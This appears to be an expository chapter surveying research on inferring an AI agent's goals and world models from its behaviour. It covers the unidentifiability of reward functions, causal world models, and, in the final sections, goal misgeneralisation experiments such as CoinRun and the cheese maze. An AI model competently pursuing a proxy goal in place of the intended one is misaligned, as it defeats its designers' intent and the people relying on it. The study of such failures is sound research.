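The same construction works for any behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build an assistant that serves a person's preferences. Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever such an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible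 shortfall.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does little to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy for any pair that fits the behaviour, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. Conversely, a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero. Another degenerate pair combines a planner that maximises the reward of the next step with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. These pairs are therefore nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, also adds only a few characters, so a person's preferences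 and their exact opposite are almost equally simple explanations.

The proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but it is only a conjecture that the intended pair is much longer. The argument for the conjecture is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to reproduce many such effects, and a faithful pair would also have to specify which of them are errors, which people disagree about and the policy doesn't determine. But if an agent does compute its choices by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for its policy may contain that planner and that reward. The intended pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones,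 so a preference for simplicity would leave them tied rather than select a degenerate pair.

A hypothesis whose program is "nearly as short" can still be much less probable. If each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. But those odds depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed standard for which languages are reasonable. In most languages, picking the largest number takes exactly as much code as picking the smallest. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting running time in addition to length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Neither helps, because degenerate pairs can be combined by using one in some states and another in the rest.

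Inferring a goal requires assumptions about the agent's rationality, because simplicity is not enough. The most common assumption is that the agent is *noisily* rational, meaning it picks better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. This excludes both the anti-rational agent and the creature of habit. The assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the mistake is then interpreted as a preference. A smoker who tries to quit but gives in every evening would appear to want every cigarette. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as impatience. They have also tried to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this has run into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and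 when they act irrationally. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. For a trained model, a good score in training does not exclude the anti-rational interpretation, because a pair and its negation behave identically and get the same score.

Armstrong and Mindermann end with a poker hand that shows what internal evidence could add. Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely. Bob is betting very confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. In this hand the two goals are opposites, yet both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a program, her code could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards and stays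 in when they are good, or from Bob's manner and stays in when they are poor.

Watching Alice play more hands would reveal part of this without the code. If Bob bet timidly with the same cards on the table, the program that relies on the cards would stay in and the one that relies on Bob's betting would fold. A player who folds against a timid opponent may want to lose, or may want to win and mistake timid betting for a sign of strong cards. The extra hands would show which information Alice uses, but we would still need an assumption about her competence to infer her goal. Even with the code, we would have to assume that a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability.

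### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Even after we assume how the agent plans, more than one reward can fit the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) follows Manski in describing the whole set of rewards that fit, then examines whether the differences between them matter for a particular purpose. The data are sufficient for that purpose if rewards that predict the same data always give the same result, which is Koopmans and Reiersol's condition for an identified feature.

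Suppose that an agent chooses between A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1. If it always chooses the best option, its choices fit the values 3, 1 and 2 equally well. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone deciding what to give the agent unless A runs out. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more. Under a standard model of noisy choice, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so this agent would pick A, B and C about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Those frequencies determine how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, in a fixed environment, noisy choices of this kind determine the ranking of all policies, while optimal choices generally determine only which policies are best.

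Error-free comparisons can also be too coarse to determine a person's goal. Someone would rank three outcomes the same way whether they valued them at 0, 1 and 10 or at 0, 9 and 10. But if they could choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, worth 5 on average, they should take the coin toss in the first case and the middle outcome in the second.

All of this assumes the right model of the noise in the agent's choices. Skalse and Abate studied what happens when that model is wrong. If the aim is only to find the best policy in the same environment, the standard model still works for any agent whose most frequent action in each state is the best one. If the aim is to rank all policies, the model can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

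A harmless ambiguity about an agent's goal can become harmful when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which an agent can steer up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so an agent that steers right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. An agent that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. The agent's choices on this grid are not enough to distinguish between two particular reward functions.

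| Move that results | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

Steering right averages (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under R₁ and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under R₂. Steering left averages −1 under both rewards, and steering up or down averages 0. An observer who assumes either reward can therefore predict the agent perfectly. On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly where it steers, an agent with R₁ would go right and an agent with R₂ would go left.

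The delivery robot shows the same effect with a different discount factor. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the trip via the shop returns 0.5 × 8 = 4 under R, so the robot should drive straight home for 5. Under R′ the trip returns 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, so it should still go to the shop.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in the dynamics or the discount factor allows pairs of rewards that disagree as much as possible, although smaller changes require more extreme rewards. This worst-case result shows that the set contains a badly wrong reward, but not that a sensible method would choose it. Knowledge about the reward can also shrink the set. In the grid, R₂ gives different rewards to moves that result from the same action, so knowing that rewards depend only on the state and the action would exclude it. Some ambiguity would remain, because the observer could still apply potential shaping,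 averaged over the states each action may lead to.

### Choosing environments and comparing experts

Since a new environment can show that an inferred reward is wrong, an experimenter can use several environments to find the right reward. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show that it values y, and how much. In one maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

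If the experimenter can impose any dynamics, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function. Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, where to stay forever, then repeats this with the preferred states until one remains. A similar contest finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states.

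Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and a third state 0.3. The agent prefers a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, and otherwise the worst, to the third state, so the third state is worth at most 0.5. It refuses the gamble at 25%, so the state is worth at least 0.25, and accepts it at 37.5%, so the state is worth at most 0.375. Ten gambles determine the value to within a thousandth. One environment can test all the states at once, so for 100 states the procedure needs 7 environments to find the best, 7 to find the worst and 10 for the gambles. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

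The agent's choices still leave the reward's zero and unit undetermined, and they can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. More would be undetermined if rewards could depend on the step taken as well as the state. The telescoping proof holds for every possible path, so changing the dynamics can't reveal potential shaping as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Few experimenters have such control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method they found misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

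An observer who cannot design environments may still find several agents with the same goal in different circumstances. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise reward plus a known bonus for varying their actions. From one expert, the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state and obtain a reward that fits:

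r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. A second expert adds another free value for each state, but both experts' formulas must give the same reward for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues show that these equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when a matrix built from the two experts' dynamics and discount factors has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

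The condition is simpler for two experts who share an environment but differ in patience. Suppose that there are two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Subtracting the table of transition probabilities for "switch" from the one for "stay" gives

[  1  −1 ]
[ −1   1 ]

and for two states the condition is that this matrix has rank 1, which it does. If both actions led to the same state, the difference would be zero and even the second expert would not help.

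Some rewards cannot be inferred from the behaviour of any number of experts. If the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, the reward could include a bonus for every rainy day. The experts cannot influence the rain, so the bonus does not change their behaviour. Amin and Singh's procedure avoids this problem only because the experimenter can make the weather depend on the agent's actions.

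These results assume that the agent competently pursues the same reward in every environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result as full observability, optimal pursuit of a utility function, perfect generalisation to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent that fails in a new maze may have a different goal, or it may not know how to get through the maze.

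### Describing a goal and having one

A reward function can describe an agent's behaviour perfectly without corresponding to anything inside the agent. Suppose two robots always take the shortest route to a charger. The planning robot calculates its route from the charger's stored coordinates, while the lookup robot follows a stored direction for each square of the floor. A reward for reaching the charger as quickly as possible predicts both equally well. But an engineer can redirect the planning robot by overwriting the coordinates, whereas the lookup robot needs new directions for much of the floor.

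Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference matters for having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) set out the two positions in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. According to Daniel Dennett, attributing a goal means adopting a level of explanation that is useful when a system is too complex to explain through its physics or design. Several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well. On this view, both robots have the goal of reaching the charger. On the rival view, which Rajcic and Søgaard associate with belief-desire accounts of action, a goal is an internal state that causes the behaviour. The coordinates in the planning robot fit that description much better than anything in the lookup robot.

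Predicting an agent's actions is too weak a test of whether it has a goal if any reward function is allowed. A reward of 1 for whatever an agent does makes every agent optimal, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pair. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness relative to a stated goal, by how well they can predict the agent's actions by assuming it pursues that goal. For the goal of eating cheese, a mouse that wanders through a maze at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best path scores highest.

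Rajcic and Søgaard object that such scores depend on how a researcher sets up the problem. In a maze without cheese, wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every possible behaviour a score of zero. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the formal model determines whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole. When two mice compete for the cheese, predicting one requires modelling how it predicts the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Goals also vary in how specific they are. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry.

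Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This conclusion is stronger than their examples support. The missing cheese and the black hole show that some environments are uninformative, and a better maze would solve that problem. The details of a goal are partly testable too, since an experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind or feed the mouse beforehand. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, and the researcher chooses the list of candidate goals. But a result can depend on a model without being a matter of opinion, as with the slope of the demand curve for fish.

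Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a network. Different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, so a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise a goal from a network's internals, may fail on a network of another kind. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, but concede that the probes may be at fault. Xu and Rivera, whose work they criticise, gave their probes the networks' activations instead of the weights. Weights are a hard test because many settings of them compute the same function, and a probe's failure to decode them does not show that the information is missing. Running each network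 on examples of both tasks would show more directly which one it had learned.

Evidence from animals better supports Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts. El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in the brains of mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's account, such a mouse need not represent its goal explicitly to reach it. Likewise, a search for a stored goal inside a network could find nothing even though the network reliably reaches its goal.

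They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. Their example is a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An experimenter could offer it yellow plastic, much as later experiments measure what maze-running agents prefer. If the mouse runs to the plastic, it may want yellow things, or it may want cheese and believe that the plastic is cheese. It makes the same choice either way, so inferring its goal requires knowing something about what it believes.

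## Inferring an agent's beliefs and its behaviour in new environments

An observer who knows that the mouse wants cheese, and sees it run to the yellow plastic, can infer that it believes the plastic is cheese. When the goal is already known, an observer can therefore use the reasoning of inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's *world model* from its choices instead. The world model is the set of assumptions about how the environment works that those choices depend on. An observer who knew both the goal and the world model could predict what the agent would do in an environment where it had not been tested.

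### Causal models

A *structural causal model* gives each variable a rule that computes its value from other variables and from unobserved influences. The unobserved influences have a probability distribution, and the rules must not run in a circle. Suppose that a barometer's needle is low on 30% of days and that it rains on exactly those days. Here are two models of the record, with U standing for an unobserved influence:

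Model 1: needle ← U, rain ← needle
Model 2: needle ← U, rain ← U

In Model 1 the needle causes the rain, and in Model 2 something else, such as air pressure, causes both. Both models predict the same record. An intervention that pushes the needle down, written do(needle = low), replaces the needle's rule with the constant "low" and leaves the other rule unchanged. Model 1 then predicts rain every day, while Model 2 still predicts rain on 30% of days.

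The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that this is the normal situation. It distinguishes questions about what happens, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened to the same individual if something had been different, which are called counterfactual questions. For almost all causal models, the answers to every question of the first kind do not determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and the answers to every question about interventions do not determine the answers to all counterfactual questions. "Almost all" means that a model whose numbers are drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

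### Two world models, two treatments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to some structural causal model. They define a belief as a probability calculated from that model. They claim only that such a model describes the agent's choices, not that the agent stores one.

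The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the consequences of every decision there. This is a strong assumption, but reasonable for an agent trained at length by trial and error. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their consequences and the resulting utility. The agent is *weakly predictable* under a given shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because in every world model that fits the data some other decision is better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

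In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The variable Z records blood pressure as 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can see a patient's type. The last two columns show what two possible world models predict if a second drug fixes Z at 1.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Recovers with A / B | Z fixed, world model 1: A / B | Z fixed, world model 2: A / B |
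|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | – | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both world models fit everything that happens to ordinary patients, so a grounded agent could have either one, and either way it would give ordinary patients treatment B. For patients who take the second drug, an agent with the first model would still choose B, and an agent with the second model would choose A. More data on ordinary patients would not help the observer predict which treatment the agent would choose for patients who take the second drug.

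The data do narrow the possibilities. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already have Z = 1. They contribute 0.4 to the recovery rate under B and 0.2 to the rate under A. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when Z = 1. In the worst case for B, all of them recover with A and none with B, so the expected utility of B minus that of A is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

In the worst case for A, its expected utility minus B's is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The preference gap between B and A, as Bellot and colleagues call it, therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. B is not necessarily the more likely choice even though most of this range favours it, because the bounds do not indicate how probable each world model is.

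Their first theorem generalises this calculation. Let z be the value that the intervention imposes and c the *context*, meaning what the agent can see about the case. Among the training cases in which the agent chose a decision d, let a be the share that had both the value z and the context c, let m be the average utility of those cases on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be the share that had some value other than z. Let a′, m′ and s′ be the same quantities for a decision d′. The observer can rule out d′ exactly when, for some other decision d,

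m·a / (a + s) > (m′·a′ + s′) / (a′ + s′).

Here s and s′ are the shares of cases that the intervention would change, and the data don't show how those cases would turn out. The left side is the lowest possible expected utility of d, reached if all the changed cases end up in context c with a utility of 0. The right side is the highest possible expected utility of d′, reached if they all end up there with a utility of 1. Without a context, both denominators equal 1. With B as d and A as d′, the left side is then 0.4 and the right side 0.8, and their difference is the −0.4 above.

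An intervention that changes few cases is therefore easier to predict. Among patients who already have Z = 1, B cures everyone and A cures half. If these patients made up more than two thirds of all patients instead of 40%, the observer could rule out A.

### Changing the assumptions

Looser assumptions widen the range. The table gives the lower bounds that Bellot and colleagues calculate for the medical agent. The worst possible value is −1.

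| Assumption | B minus A | A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but it pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded agent, new population in which 90% have Z = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
| Grounded agent, shift in Z of an unknown kind | −1 | −1 |

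The last row holds for any grounded agent, whatever the data. If we know only which variables a shift affects, past behaviour gives no information about what the agent will prefer after the shift. The third row drops the assumption of a known goal but requires a known link between the proxy and recovery. Without that link, both bounds fall to −1.

Other assumptions narrow the range. One is that the agent is also grounded in a second environment where an experimenter has already made part of the change. Another is that no unobserved factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Setting Z to 1 would then have the same effect as finding it at 1, so B would cure everyone and A would cure half, and a grounded agent that knew this would choose B. The hidden patient types in the example violate this assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version, in which the assumption holds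 among patients who share some observed characteristic, narrows the range, though not necessarily to a single answer. Asking a language model what it would do could also add information, but they warn that its answer might not match its later behaviour.

Beliefs about fairness and harm are harder to infer because both are counterfactual. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if its expected utility would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Suppose that 70% of the patients in one group recover under a treatment. The agent may believe that none of the group's patients would have recovered as members of the other group, or that all of them would have. The fairness gap, which is the counterfactual recovery rate minus the actual one, could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Because this range always includes 0 and has a width of 1, behaviour cannot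 show that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is even roughly fair.

Harm is somewhat easier to infer. A treatment harms a patient who does not recover with it but would have recovered with the alternative. If 60% of patients recover with B and 40% with A, the share that B harms could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, reaching 40% if B fails everyone whom A would cure. Bellot and colleagues' printed formula gives this range here, but it appears to contain an error, because it assigns the maximum harm when both treatments always work. Their definition implies that the harm from B lies between the larger of 0 and (A's rate − B's rate) and the smaller of A's rate and (1 − B's rate).

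### Recovering causes from choices under many shifts

An agent's behaviour reveals far more if the agent copes well with many different shifts. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a stronger result than Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They object that the theorem establishes only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could be the same for every state. Their own result concerns an agent that is told which shift has occurred, and whose expected utility is never more than δ below the best possible, a shortfall known as *regret*. The shifts include interventions on any variable in the environment and random mixtures of such interventions. If δ is zero, then for almost all tasks of a certain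 kind, the agent's choices determine the full causal model of everything that influences its utility.

The barometer example illustrates the procedure. An agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. It earns 1 for carrying it in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows this wants to find out whether the agent believes that pushing the barometer's needle down causes rain.

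1. The observer announces do(needle = low). The agent leaves the umbrella at home, so it considers rain less likely than not.
2. The observer picks an intervention under which the known utility favours the opposite choice. Here this is do(rain), which makes carrying the umbrella better by 1.
3. The observer announces a mixture: somebody will push the needle down with probability q and otherwise make it rain. As q rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches from carrying the umbrella to leaving it. Suppose that it switches at q = 5/7.
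4. At that point both choices are equally good, so 5/7 times the advantage of leaving the umbrella after the needle is pushed equals 2/7 times 1. The advantage is therefore 0.4. If p is the probability of rain, the advantage is also (1 − p) − p, which gives p = 0.3.
5. The observer repeats the procedure with do(needle = high). If p is again 0.3, the agent's choices treat the needle as having no effect on rain.

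Once the observer knows how the direct causes of utility behave, they can apply the same method to the causes of those causes, and so on upstream.

An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the estimate of p lies between 0.26 and 0.33. For small δ, the error grows in proportion to δ. The observer may then miss weak causal links but will not infer links that don't exist. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments and found that it recovered causal structure much better than guessing, even from agents with fairly high regret.

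Their proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as labelling a photograph. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do affect it, such as a robot that moves around a factory and handles tools. Their algorithm queries the agent's optimal policy under different shifts and can use causal knowledge that the observer already has.

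These theorems are consistent with the medical example because they assume an observer with much more data. Someone who could see what the medical agent does when Z is fixed at 1 would not need to predict it. The recovered model is useful for other purposes, such as predicting what the agent would do if it were given a different goal. But the theorems apply only to an agent that is competent under every shift in the class, including shifts in which someone sets whether it rains. A tester who has tried a few of these shifts does not know whether the agent is competent under all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model.

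### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

A second procedure keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that accepts instructions to reach states in a given order, or to achieve either of two such sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. The observer wants to recover the probability of each possible result of each action.

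Suppose that a robot that steers right from a certain square slips with probability 0.35. The observer sets it a task involving ten attempts to steer right from that square, with a return to the square after each. The robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- start by steering right, then slip at most k times in the ten attempts;
- start by steering left, then slip more than k times.

For k = 2, the robot has a 26% chance of success if it starts by steering right and a 74% chance if it starts by steering left, so a robot that chooses well starts left. For k = 3, the chances are 51% and 49%, so it starts right. The observer estimates the probability of slipping by dividing the k at which the robot switches by the number of attempts, which gives 3/10 = 0.3. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 35, which gives the exact value, 0.35. The observer needs only the robot's first move for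 each k, so the robot never has to make the attempts. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

The robot need not be perfect. If it achieves every such goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability, then with N attempts the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.35 and N = 100, this is 0.05 for a perfect robot, 0.07 for one that achieves half the best possible probability, and 0.15 for one that achieves a tenth. Longer goals therefore compensate for poor performance, except when events are rare. If the robot slipped once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts would put the probability of a slip at zero, and the robot could meet the standard without knowing about such slips.

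We can learn nothing about these probabilities from the behaviour of an agent whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent can pursue its goals perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, without knowing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that, for this kind of agent, each transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50 (a measure of how many steps a goal has), the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability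 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state, to less general agents, and to agents that choose partly at random, for which the recovered model is less accurate.

A world model recovered in this way would not settle the medical example. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It needs to know how often a low barometer needle and rain will occur together after each of its actions, but not what would happen if somebody moved the needle. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

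### What an extracted model proves

Both procedures take the goal as given, so a mistake about the goal produces a mistake about beliefs. In the umbrella example, an agent that minds getting wet as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing, and puts the chance of rain at 3 in 10, switches at q = 5/7. An agent that minds getting wet twice as much, and puts the chance of rain at 1 in 15, switches at the same point. The observer can distinguish them by offering a mixture of certain rain and certain dry weather, because the agent's own estimate of the chance of rain then doesn't affect its choice. The first agent switches when the probability of dry weather is 1/2, and the second when it is 2/3. The observer therefore doesn't always need to know the goal in advance, provided that the agent believes the announced probabilities. This check isn't available with an ordinary record of choices, where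 nobody controls the outcomes.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table of first moves would pass the same test. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so a table with the right first move for 100 goals per probability would have 200,000 entries, which is easy to store. The observer could recover every probability from the points at which the first move switches, although the table contains no probabilities. As with the lookup robot and the planning robot, if one transition probability changed, an engineer would have to change many entries in the table but only one number in a planner.

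Even a table only 100 times as large as the model is wasteful, and an agent that handles a much wider range of goals would need a far larger one. A trained network therefore plausibly computes its choices from a compact set of shared quantities, but neither the theorems nor the experiments prove this. The agents in the experiments were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. Recovering that model from their choices shows that the procedure works, but it leaves open whether a network trained without a built-in model would develop one.

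Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. In that sense, the table has one. A stricter definition requires a structure that the agent consults. If the table and the planner make the same choice for every goal, their behaviour in the original environment cannot show which of them has a world model in this stricter sense. An engineer with access to the planner's internals could change the stored probability and check whether the planner's choices shift together for all the goals that depend on that probability.

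## Training environments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

An agent's designers choose its training environments, so they can try to set its goal in advance instead of inferring it afterwards. The *intended goal* is what they want the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for the same behaviour in most or all training situations. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent behaves as intended in training but competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. This is different from merely getting stuck in a new situation, and usually more dangerous, because the agent can still use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

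### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, one of them in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

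The reward function was correct, but in every training level the agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor test of whether it is seeking the coin, because an agent running to the right often hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that chose at random between three rightward moves.

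Other proxies also fitted the training levels, such as reaching the wall at the end. To test this one, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the *critic*, a part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

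How much the training levels must vary to separate the goal from a proxy depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a proxy until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

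### Levels that distinguish two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a formal problem. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy gives 1 for reaching the corner. A *level* is a maze with a specific arrangement of walls, starting point for the mouse and position for the cheese.

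A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Any maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. Suppose the cheese is in a dead end far from the corner, and a mouse that heads straight for it gets a return of 0.9. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.9.

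Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study shifts where β is larger than α, and the worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Standard training aims for the highest average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the exact best policy, so they assume only that it ends within some small amount ε of the best average. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their first theorem concerns the case

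α ≤ ε.

At least one policy that counts as successfully trained then pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return for the intended goal. The proof constructs such a policy by having it follow the proxy everywhere. It loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, C = 0.5 and β = 90%, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

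The theorem shows only that training could return such a policy. It covers two situations that call for different remedies. If α is 0, the intended goal and the proxy both fit the training rewards perfectly, and even exact optimisation cannot separate them. This is a failure of identification, like the ambiguity between reward functions that explain the same choices. If α is positive but no larger than ε, the training levels contain evidence against the proxy, but ignoring it reduces reward too little for training to rule the policy out. More exact training would help in this second situation.

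The second theorem replaces the average return with regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. Imagine an adversary that sees the agent's policy and picks the levels where its regret is highest. Training now looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

minimise over policies [ maximum over level distributions ( regret ) ].

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the example, the policy that follows the proxy has a regret above 0.5 in the distinguishing levels, so it is not within ε of the minimum when ε is 0.02. This is true whatever the size of α, even if the designers do not know what the proxy is.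 But the adversary must be able to choose any level that could occur in deployment. If the agent sees only part of each level, there may be no policy that does well in all of them, which would weaken the guarantee.

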